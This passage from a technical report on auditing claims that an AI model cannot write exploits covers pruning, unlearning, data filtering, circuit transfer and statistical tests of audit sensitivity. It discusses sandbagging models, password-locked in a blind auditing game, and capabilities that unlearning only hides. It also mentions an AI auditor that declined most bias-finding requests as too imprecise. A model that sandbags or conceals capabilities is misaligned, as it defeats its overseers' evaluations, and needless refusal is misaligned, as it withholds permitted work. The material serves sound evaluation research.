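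The method has to start from a known set of main components, and for a removal claim that set is whatever the developer deleted. If M still writes an exploit in 2% of attempts, the auditor can look for components whose ablation affects exploit writing more than it did before the deletion.

Searching one component at a time is also unreliable at the finer scale of individual features. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, replaced single transcoder features in two language models and often saw no change, which they attribute to redundancy and compensation. On average, only about 185 features had a measurable effect in one model and about 255 in the other. A developer who ablates M's features one by one and finds that none affects its exploits has therefore shown very little.

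### Backups or counterweights

Researchers disagree about whether any component starts compensating after another is ablated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of the later components were already counteracting the ablated one. Suppose a neuron adds 10 points to the right answer's score, and a later neuron subtracts 30% of whatever the first one adds. Deleting the first neuron also removes the 3-point subtraction, so the score falls by 7 points instead of 10. The later neuron appears to have compensated for the loss, but it is following the same rule as before.

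To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a neuron's signal instead of only deleting it. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears would not respond at first and then rise suddenly, while a counterweight would respond in proportion throughout. In four models that judge whether statements are true, 68 of the 81 later parts they examined responded in proportion. Of those 68, 52 acted as counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name circuit were also counterweights.

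If this is right, an auditor may be able to predict from the weights which parts will compensate. The more closely a later part's input weights matched the first neuron's output, the more strongly it tended to respond, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the researchers had selected parts whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsity. The proportional rule also holds only for signals of normal strength.

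*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that backup heads can respond less directly to an ablation. In Pythia-410M, backup heads contributed more when the researchers fully ablated certain earlier heads, but not when they cut only the direct connection between those earlier heads and the backup heads. The net response also grew as the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, so compensation after a small deletion is a poor guide to compensation after a large one.

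Deleting a neuron can do more than erase its signal. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Fixing it at 4 for every statement erases the distinction. Pruning sets it to zero, far below its usual value for false statements, which could push the model towards answering "false" every time. The model's accuracy would then fall on true statements and might rise on false ones. The developer would be wrong to attribute the drop on true statements to lost information alone.

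### Pruning away a skill

Selective pruning deletes the neurons that matter most to an unwanted skill and least to everything else. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used it mainly to remove coding ability. They ran each model on code and on general text, and measured a neuron's importance to each as its average activity, ignoring the sign. The score that decides which neurons to delete is

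score = importance on code / (importance on general text + a small constant)

A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6. One that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1, so it is deleted later even though it is more active on code. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, partly because backups can appear after other neurons are deleted. This worked slightly better than deleting them all at once.

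| What they tried to remove | Effect on the target | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, in a model with 6.7 billion parameters | Accuracy at predicting code fell by about 35% | Accuracy on general text fell by 5% |
| The same, with more pruning | Fell by about 80% | Fell by 20% |
| Toxic comments, in Llama 2 7B | Toxic share of comments fell from 1.5% to 0% | Score on a general knowledge test fell from 33.6 to 33.0 |
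| Recognising rockets, in an image classifier | Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 0% | Accuracy on other classes fell from 89.8% to 89.4% |

Pruning cleanly removed a narrow class of images, but not coding. A model that has lost 35% of its accuracy on code can still predict a good deal of it, and further pruning harms the model's other abilities. Python was harder to separate from other programming than programming was from general text. Writing exploits has so much in common with ordinary programming that removing it from M would probably harm M's other abilities too.

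Results also depended on the model. The largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on general text was about 60 percentage points in one model with 1.3 billion parameters, but 46 in the similarly sized Pythia-1.4B. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the difference comes from dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and, they think, makes the remaining ones more specialised. Pythia's developers did not use dropout.

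An average over general text can hide the loss of a particular skill. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) argues that the effect of such pruning on a model's overall capabilities remains unknown. For M, the auditor should ask for separate scores on neighbouring skills, such as debugging C and explaining security patches. These would show whether M has lost skill at exploits in particular or at programming in general.

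The rocket result comes with an unusually good comparison, a classifier retrained from scratch without any rockets. That classifier also scored 0% on rockets, so on this test the pruned model did no better than one that had never learned the class. This is evidence that the behaviour was gone, but it does not show how quickly each classifier would learn to recognise rockets if trained to.

Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to remove a skill more thoroughly than methods that hide it. They did not measure how much training would bring the skill back, because retraining language models was too expensive. Zhang's results give some reason to doubt that pruned skills stay lost. Zhang's image classifiers that lost 70% of their weights returned to within a few points of their original accuracy after further training, though those that lost 90% stayed about 20 points below it. Zhang was not trying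 to remove a particular skill, and the training may have taught the lost abilities again from scratch. Even so, an auditor can't assume that a skill is permanently gone because weights were deleted.

### Unlearning and what retraining recovers

Unlearning methods usually remove knowledge by training the model rather than by deleting parts of it. Some increase the model's loss on unwanted text while keeping it low on other text. Others train the model on wrong answers. A method called RMU disturbs the model's activations on hazardous prompts and preserves them on harmless ones.

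A low score after unlearning may mean only that the knowledge has become harder to reach. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods, including RMU. Putting five examples in the prompt or rewording the question could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Training the models on unrelated data almost completely restored their original performance.

The recovery from unrelated data suggests that most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, because such data can't supply the missing answers. A capability could also return without an attacker, since a customer who fine-tunes M on recipes or a developer who releases a routine update could undo the unlearning by accident.

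*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as completely removed when the model's weights have zero mutual information with it, which means that no method could recover the fact from the weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. A model has completely lost that fact if its weights would be the same, apart from random variation in training, had the founding date been 1949.

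Nobody can directly check whether unlearning removed facts from a large model or only kept the model from giving them, so Deeb and Roger use retraining to estimate it. They choose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of separate historical events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts, or 628 questions, and test it on the remaining 157. The retraining can't teach the model the facts in the test, but it may undo whatever was keeping the model from giving them.

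For facts from the model's original training, this recovered at least 88% of the accuracy with every unlearning method used. The figure applies to unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning might hide more, but it would reduce that accuracy further.

The 88% recovery rate is a ratio of two raw accuracies, so it includes correct guesses. Suppose the questions have four options and the original model scores 70% after the same retraining. The unlearned model then scores 61.6%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, it has recovered 36.6 of 45 points, or 81%, which is still most of the knowledge. But a model that had lost everything and guessed would have a raw recovery rate of 36%, so an auditor should not expect a rate of zero when the knowledge has truly been removed.

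Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning may look more robust when researchers first teach a model some facts by fine-tuning and then remove those facts. A developer's demonstration on freshly taught facts is therefore weak evidence about knowledge from the original training. Probes can't replace retraining as a test, because they do badly on models treated with RMU even though specially written prompts can still extract the hidden knowledge.

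This test works for facts because knowing one date doesn't reveal another, but learning part of a skill usually helps with the rest. If M trains on 600 exercises about memory flaws, it may learn methods that solve the other 150, whether or not it had the skill before. The auditor again needs a negative control to interpret the recovery of a skill.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

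Developers can avoid having to remove a capability by filtering the relevant material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with a harmless stand-in for the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data.

Their filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The strictest version discards all of these, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. Another version passes some of them to a small classifier, which decides whether each one is really about the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

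The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas researchers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. This result is much better evidence that a capability cannot easily return than a low score right after unlearning, because it shows how much retraining the models withstood.

The claim covers only attacks that use up to 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models had trained on. A better-funded attacker could use more. The result also comes from fairly small models tested largely with multiple-choice questions.

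When a filtered model fails closed-book questions, its developer can claim that it does not know the material, but not that it could not use it. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool supplied it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text helped prevent this, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with retrieved documents. If M has web access, the auditor should test it with web access.

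### A worked comparison with a model that never had the skill

Suppose the developer has pruned M and the auditor wants to know whether this removed M's ability to write exploits. The auditor again trains M alongside a positive and a negative control, this time counting the examples each model needs to reach 90% of M's score before pruning. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Examples needed |
|---|---|
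| A copy of M that has the skill but hides it | 30 |
| M after pruning | 50 |
| A similar model that never learned the skill | 5,000 |

M needs fifty examples, a hundredth as many as the model that starts from nothing. Fifty are evidently too few to teach the skill, so most of what M needed must already have been in its weights. The pruning suppressed the skill, perhaps by deleting the last step of a longer process or the neurons that started it.

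The evidence would point to removal if M needed roughly 5,000 examples while the copy that hides the skill still needed about 30. The result should also hold for other training methods and sets of examples, and training on unrelated data should not raise M's score. If M needed 1,000 examples, it may have kept some parts of the skill, such as knowledge of how memory works, and lost the rest.

Deeb and Roger criticise tests of relearning speed because they usually lack a reliable baseline. The negative control provides one, but the comparison is fair only if pruning has not made M slower at learning in general. The auditor can check this, too, with an invented programming language. Suppose M and the untaught model each need 5,000 examples to learn exploits, but M needs 2,000 to learn the new language and the untaught model needs only 200. M is then ten times slower at learning something new.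 If it had really lost the skill, we would expect it to need about 50,000 examples of exploits, so needing only 5,000 suggests that it kept much of the skill.

Some methods are designed to make a model hard to fine-tune. If that is why every training run within the agreed budget fails to restore the capability in M, the developer can claim that the capability is hard to restore, but not that it is gone.

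A comparison model that never learned the skill is expensive, because someone has to train it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers have such a pair for one area of biology. Most auditors won't have a comparison model for a frontier model, but they can still run the most important part of the test. If M regains the skill after training on 50 examples, the claim that the capability cannot easily return is false, whether M remembered the skill or learned it again.

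## Deciding whether a result carries over to other tasks, prompts and model versions

An audit covers particular tasks, prompts and weights, but the people who rely on it usually care about others as well. The test tasks in the claim about M are small C programs, while the worry is about attacks on real software. Attackers will write prompts in many more styles than the few the auditor's engineers use. The developer may also replace the tested weights with a later checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved further into training.

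Extending a negative result to other tasks, prompts or model versions requires a separate argument for each. Some developers will base that argument on circuits, reasoning that two tasks with the same circuit need the same ability.

### Two ways to compare circuits

Researchers can count the parts that two circuits have in common. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity:

J = parts in both circuits / parts in at least one of them

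If circuit A has 12 connections, circuit B has 10, and 8 belong to both, then 14 belong to at least one, and J is 8/14, or 0.57.

Researchers can test whether a circuit found for task A also works on task B. They measure the faithfulness of A's circuit on B's prompts and compare it with that of B's own circuit. If B's circuit scores 0.95, A's circuit transfers if it scores 0.93 but not if it scores 0.30.

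These measures can disagree. Circuit A lacks two of circuit B's connections, and if B's task depends on one of them, circuit A will fail on that task despite the overlap. A network may also have several routes that do the same job, so two searches can find circuits that overlap little but work equally well on both tasks. Overlap also depends on size: if a circuit of 10 connections lies wholly inside one of 40, J is only 0.25.

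### Variants of a single task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made both comparisons for variants of four simple tasks in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name what one of the boxes contains. Another is the Mary-and-John task, with variants that add a third person or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

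For each variant, they searched for a circuit using 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of the model's connections. They then tested the circuit on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit performed worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain.

Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In total, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded, or 63%. Because 101 of the pairs come from the box task, this is not a general success rate. Some of the failures involved changes that a reader would hardly notice. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. Replacing names with letters stopped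 transfer in both directions in all three models.

Overlap was a poor guide to which circuits would transfer. These results are from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompts tested | Where the transferred circuit came from | Overlap | Faithfulness of the prompts' own circuit | Faithfulness of the transferred circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | Sums in words | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Sums in words | Sums in digits | 0.35 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
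| First box | Eighth box | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Eighth box | First box | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

The two arithmetic circuits have less in common than the two box circuits, yet they transfer far better.

Average overlap between the circuits for different variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what varied. Random sets of connections overlapped by 0.026, but even circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58. Much of the apparent difference between variants may therefore come from the search for circuits.

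The transfer test has a weakness too, because it penalises only shortfalls. In Qwen, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, while the first-box circuit scored 0.80. Rai and colleagues counted this as a successful transfer, although a circuit that scores 22% above the full model is not reproducing the model's behaviour. The 63% figure may therefore be too high.

The same study also showed that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. A search on equal numbers of sums and box questions returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on sums. The mixed circuit contained connections from both. This did not always happen. With a cruder search method, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on sums but only 0.08 on boxes.

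Reporting one faithful circuit for a whole test set therefore doesn't show that M handles every prompt the same way. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by which connections matter to each, then extracting a circuit for every group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, this grouping largely separated the two variants. For other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. An auditor can therefore use the groups to decide what to test, but cannot treat them as a finding.

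### Different circuits that do the same job

Circuits sometimes look specialised even though they perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of unrelated words in which the opening words return near the end. The model had to copy the word that followed them the first time. The researchers kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using four bands of word frequency and a mixed set.

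Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (0.385 versus 0.366 in the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters). To test whether the difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared for only one band and added them to a core common to all the bands. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. The researchers call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

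Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rare words. The researchers attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt when given one cue and answering from memorised pairs when given another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit comparison found differences in both structure and function. This makes it less likely that the tests missed a separate mechanism for rare words, although they would not have detected one that differed only in what happens inside a component.

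When scoring a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component, instead of only the connections that the search selected. This raised the measured accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points. The extra connections may make a circuit seem to work on tasks for which it lacks essential connections, so an auditor reading a transfer result should ask for the score that uses only the selected connections.

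### Parts that every task uses

Earlier studies gave some reason to expect tasks to reuse components. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that the Mary-and-John task and a task about coloured objects shared about 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 medium. Nainani and colleagues studied reuse across variants of a prompt that same year. But the 78% figure came from one extraction per task, and it counted whole heads, which may do different things in the two tasks.

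High overlap can also mean that the circuits are too coarse to distinguish tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average when built from attention heads and whole layers of neurons.

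Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of the circuit components that mattered for one task also mattered for the others.

The circuits that the two search methods produced for the same task also overlapped by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between different tasks under the first method. If the developer had used different methods to find M's circuits for debugging and for writing exploits, an auditor would learn nothing from comparing them.

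Unlike the coarse circuits, circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied across its examples. Ablating a task's own neurons damaged performance on it far more than ablating another task's neurons. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with 89% for the coarse circuits. A neuron circuit may therefore describe how the model handled particular prompts without describing how it does the task in general.

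### Heads that matter but do not carry the task

A developer might try to avoid these problems by identifying what a particular component does. If an attention head in M selected the operation "write an exploit", the developer could check whether that head is active on new tasks. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested such claims about attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and adding times.

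The most detailed case concerns clock times in Qwen2.5-7B. The logarithms in the original results are converted here into approximate changes in probability.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablate five selected heads | The right answer became about 6.5 times less likely, but at most 1.6 times less likely on other kinds of task. |
| Restore the leading head's normal activity in the same prompt | This repaired 82% of the damage. |
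| Move that activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | The addition prompt's answer became about 3.4 times more likely. |
| Move it from another subtraction prompt instead | That prompt's answer became about 3.8 times more likely. |

A probe could also identify the kind of task from the activity of the selected heads. The last row shows that the swap had at least as much effect when both prompts asked for subtraction, so the leading head's activity evidently carried general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. The other rows alone would have suggested such an instruction.

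Quirke ran the full test in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and found no clean transfer in any of them. This does not show that the models contain no such instruction. The method recovered known task signals when it inserted them into prompts that left the task open, but it was less successful when the signal had to override a task that the prompt already specified, as the main experiments required. It recovered an overriding signal in only one of three small models trained for that check.

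Attention heads identified on one task can still matter on another. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of Bs and Cs and found the heads through which the number of each letter affected its preference for "yes" or "no". They then asked the model, in ordinary English, whether more reports described an item as open or as closed. Ablating eight heads chosen using only the letter strings lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

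Yet the same researchers got uneven results when they just reordered the letters. They tested how well a set of heads chosen for one ordering could reproduce the effect of the letter counts in another. Scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than leaving the model unchanged.

### Changing the prompt format

A model can fail in one prompt format while containing a mechanism that works in another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of the same words while varying the wording of the instruction or the number of examples in the prompt. Accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts.

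Researchers looked for attention heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task. If the task is to give opposites, such a head might produce "opposite" or "reverse". Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads appeared both when the prompt gave instructions and when it gave only examples. The criterion was loose, since a head counted if one of its top ten words matched a prepared list on at least 10% of prompts.

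An intervention provides better evidence. These heads were less active on prompts that the model answered wrongly. Yang and colleagues corrected some of the wrong answers by replacing the heads' activity with a strengthened version of their average activity on successful prompts. Where this worked, the model had failed because it did not use the mechanism strongly enough.

A fourfold difference in success rate between formats is enough to change the verdict on M. If M's true success rate is 0.5% in the format the auditor used and 2% in another, the auditor could correctly find that the rate is under the 1% limit, yet an attacker who used the other format would exceed it. The auditor should break the results down by format and extend the claim to a new format only after testing it.

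### A claim about a task nobody tested

Suppose the developer has examined how M analyses small C programs and found no mechanism for writing exploits there. It now wants to claim that M has no mechanism for attacking web browsers either. As the box task illustrates, a model may use different mechanisms for tasks that look the same, so ruling out the mechanism M would use on small programs does not rule out another that it might use on browsers.

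The developer cannot instead use low circuit overlap to argue that browser attacks would need a circuit unlike any that M uses for permitted work, such as debugging. The copying experiments show that very different circuits can do the same job. Nor would high overlap prove that M can attack browsers, because the shared parts may be ones that every task needs.

Circuit comparisons are more useful for refuting a claim or choosing the next test. If the auditor finds that a mechanism M uses for debugging also lets it exploit a flaw, the claim that M has no mechanism for exploits is false. If a circuit's faithfulness drops sharply on longer programs, M may be handling them in another way, and the auditor should test more of them.

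### When failure on an easier task counts

When developers cannot test the harmful task itself, they often test an easier one. They argue, for example, that if M cannot find a flaw in a short program, it cannot attack a large one. This argument works when the easier task is a true prerequisite, so that nobody can do the harmful task without doing the easier one first. M's success rate on the harmful task then cannot exceed its success rate on the prerequisite under the same conditions. If M finds a flaw in under 1% of attempts, it will both find and exploit that flaw in under 1% of attempts.

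The argument fails if M can do the harder task without the prerequisite skill. M might get into the system by guessing a password, which requires no knowledge of memory flaws. An attacker might supply the missing step, for example by giving M a published description of the flaw. A prerequisite test also needs as much elicitation as any other, because a model that refuses or sandbags on the easy task may not do so on the hard one.

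A model may do well on a task without doing well on a version that people find easier. In the box experiments, Qwen2.5-7B named the right object 64% of the time when the prompt listed two boxes and 98% of the time when it listed eight in the same format. Rai and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps the longer list makes it clearer what kind of answer should follow. An auditor who tested only two boxes and assumed that eight would be harder would have greatly underestimated the model's accuracy with eight.

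Developers may also break an attack into steps, test each one separately and multiply the success rates, but the product is not an upper limit on M's chance of completing the whole attack. If an attack has ten steps and M succeeds at each 60% of the time, the product is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, and a developer might claim a success rate of under 1%. If M can detect a failed step and retry it once, and the two tries are independent, its chance of completing each step rises to 84% and its chance of completing all ten rises to 17%. Information that M gathers about a network early on can also make later steps easier. The auditor should therefore ask for complete runs as well.

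Failure on a prerequisite is most convincing when the auditor can explain why every route to the larger task depends on it, and when M still fails after the auditor tries to supply it. If M cannot write a working exploit even after the auditor tells it where the flaw is and what causes it, that is better evidence about whether M can attack larger programs than a failure to find the flaw, because it applies even to attackers who already have that information.

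### From one version to the next

Two checkpoints with the same model name can differ enough to matter. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a 32-step attack against a simulated network. One checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer one did so in 6 of 10.

These results do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better. If two equally able checkpoints had nine successes between them in 20 runs, the newer one would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The first checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, which gives a 95% upper limit of 61% on its success rate. That test therefore could not support a claim that the first checkpoint would succeed less than half the time, let alone that its successor would.

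Findings about a model's internals also need rechecking. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe work by Tigges and colleagues, who followed circuits for two tasks through the training of Pythia models. The models' overall method stayed stable while the individual components that carried it out changed. A probe or ablation aimed at one head may therefore miss the mechanism in the next checkpoint, even if the model still does the task the same way.

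Some researchers hope to predict a large model's circuits from a smaller, related model. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used five tasks to train a map from the components of a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to those of a 3-billion-parameter one. They then used the map to predict the larger model's circuit for a sixth task. They scored each prediction by its faithfulness averaged over a range of circuit sizes.

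Predicted circuits averaged 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a random map and 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model. The predictions beat the direct search, so 0.38 is evidently a low standard, and matching it would not show that a circuit is right. Predictions were worse when the models differed more in size, and much worse for Qwen-2.5 models.

Even a perfect map from a small model's components to those of its larger successor would not help much in showing that the successor lacks a capability. The map starts from components that matter for a behaviour in the small model, so it cannot reveal abilities that only the larger model has, which are the ones an auditor of that model should be looking for.

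### Changes that call for a new audit

An expiry date protects against gradual change, but some events should invalidate a claim immediately. Whether an event affects a particular claim depends on the claim's content.

| Change | Claims it can make false | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, from further training or fine-tuning | All of them | Behavioural tests, and any probes or ablations the claim relies on |
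| New tools, longer memory or access to search | "Not elicitable" and "not used" | Behavioural tests with the additions switched on |
| Customers can fine-tune the model, or the developer publishes the weights | "Not elicitable" on a budget without fine-tuning | A training test with controls |
| A different system prompt or filter | "Not used", and any claim about the system with its safeguards on | Tests of the deployed system |
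| A new group of users or a new purpose | "Not used" | The review of usage logs and the choice of threat scenario |
| Better prompts or agent software become public | "Not elicitable", if the method fits the agreed budget | The same tasks with the new method |

New tools and prompts cannot make a "no mechanism" claim false, but they can expose a mechanism that was there all along.

Repeating a full audit after every small update may cost too much. The auditor could instead run 50 fresh tasks on each new version of M and order a full test if that version succeeds at any. If the update had raised M's success rate to 6%, this check would detect the change about 95% of the time. It would miss a rise to 2% about 36% of the time, so a pass justifies postponing the full test but not renewing the claim. The check would also give a false alarm about 22% of the time for a version with a success rate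 of 0.5%, which still satisfies the claim.

The auditor should compare each version with the last one that had a full audit, not with the version just before it. If ten updates in a row each raise M's success rate by a quarter, the rate will climb from 0.3% to 2.8%, even though no single update looks important.

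## Testing the audit method on models whose capabilities are known

An auditor might run every kind of test described so far on M and find no sign that it can write exploits. How reassuring that is depends on how often the same tests would find the ability in a model that has it. If they would miss it nine times in ten, the auditor has learned very little.

### What a negative finding is worth

A method's sensitivity is the probability that it finds a capability that is present. Its specificity is the probability that it finds nothing when the capability is absent. To work out how likely M is to have the capability after a negative finding, the auditor also needs a prior, which is the probability they would have given before the audit. Bayes' theorem then gives

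P(present, given nothing found) = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × specificity]

Suppose the prior is 30% and the specificity is 90%. Of 1,000 models like M, 300 would have the capability and 700 would not. A method with a sensitivity of 80% would miss the capability in 60 of the 300 and correctly find nothing in 630 of the 700. Of the 690 models in which it found nothing, 60, or about 9%, would have the capability.

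| Sensitivity | Capable models missed, out of 300 | All models in which the method finds nothing | Share of those that have the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 645 | 2% |
| 80% | 60 | 690 | 9% |
| 50% | 150 | 780 | 19% |
| 10% | 270 | 900 | 30% |

In the last row the audit changes nothing, because the method finds nothing in 90% of models whether or not they have the capability.

Specificity has less effect on a negative finding. If a method has a sensitivity of 80%, a negative finding lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 30% to 9% at 90% specificity, and to 11% at 70% specificity. Specificity matters much more for a positive finding, which raises the probability to 77% at 90% specificity but to only 53% at 70%.

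The prior is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. Someone who starts at 60% would still be at 25% after a negative finding from the method with 80% sensitivity. The auditor should therefore report the method's sensitivity and specificity, so that readers can apply their own priors.

### Positive and negative controls

The auditor estimates sensitivity by running the method on positive controls, like those in the training tests, and counting how many it detects. Running the method on negative controls, which lack the capability, gives an estimate of specificity.

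Without a positive control, a strict test and a useless one can give the same result. Chen and colleagues faced this problem with their RNA design system, which solved 43 of 60 targets according to a folding program it had used while designing. A program the system had never used confirmed only 2 of the 43. The second program also confirmed 26 designs that an existing solver produced for the same targets, so it was not simply rejecting nearly everything, and the low score was evidence against the system's designs.

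*Did you lie?* (2026) gives an example of what negative controls can reveal. It asked ordinary models eleven yes/no questions about sandbagging, such as whether they were trained to underperform on certain evaluations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave false, self-incriminating answers to three of the questions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so on six. An auditor who had questioned only a suspect model might have taken such answers as confessions.

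A handful of controls is too few to estimate either rate precisely. If a method detects all n independent positive controls, the 95% lower limit on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/n), by the same reasoning as for a run of failed attempts. Detecting three out of three supports a sensitivity of at least 37%, while supporting 80% takes 14 out of 14 and supporting 95% takes 59 out of 59. Suppose M's auditor detects 14 of 20 controls, giving an estimated sensitivity of 70% with a lower limit of 49%. A negative audit result would lower a prior of 30% to about 13% using the estimate, but only to about 20% using the lower limit.

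Liu and Yang (2026) used both kinds of control to test GPT-6 Astra as an auditor in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks had learned an artificial relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold, and others had not. Before using a network as a positive control, they checked that it had learned the relationship at no less than half the intended strength. With a tool for running calculations, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had learned one and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks that had not.

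Some of those runs were repeats. Together, the runs covered nine combinations of network size and relationship, and five sizes of network with no relationship. If only these 14 setups count as independent, the results support a sensitivity of at least 72% and a specificity of at least 55%.

An audit's sensitivity also depends on the whole procedure, including the instructions. When Astra had no tools and only a one-sentence instruction, it declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair a biased prediction, usually saying the request was too imprecise to answer. After Liu and Yang told it to make reasonable assumptions and continue, it declined none of 24. A developer who uses a language model to audit M should therefore test that auditor with the exact prompt and tools it will use on M.

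### A blind search for sandbagging models

The most relevant test of this kind for capability claims is a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that were benign. The sandbagging models were password-locked, so the researchers could confirm their real capabilities. A second team, which did not know which models were which, had to identify the sandbaggers and the tasks on which they underperformed.

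The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging they assigned to each model.

| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
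| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly before they could train the models, and two afterwards. At the halfway point, they considered Cedar the only model fit to deploy. The percentages they gave are probably more extreme than their real beliefs, because winning required giving at least 90% for each sandbagger and at most 50% for each benign model.

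The auditors made most of their early mistakes because they had no good standard for normal behaviour. They looked for prompts that raised a model's score by a suspicious amount, but some benign models improved more than Cedar did, even in response to unrelated text. Comparing models with a small trusted model did not help much, because different benign models responded to different prompts. Yew had the same underlying abilities as that trusted model, but the auditors expected it to be stronger, so they read its ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging.

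Deception probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also gave false alarms on other models, and the auditors did not rely on them. As a control, the auditors told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's reading rose as the score fell. Oak's probe failed this check, so they disregarded its reading. This prevented an error, because later analysis showed that the reading was uninformative.

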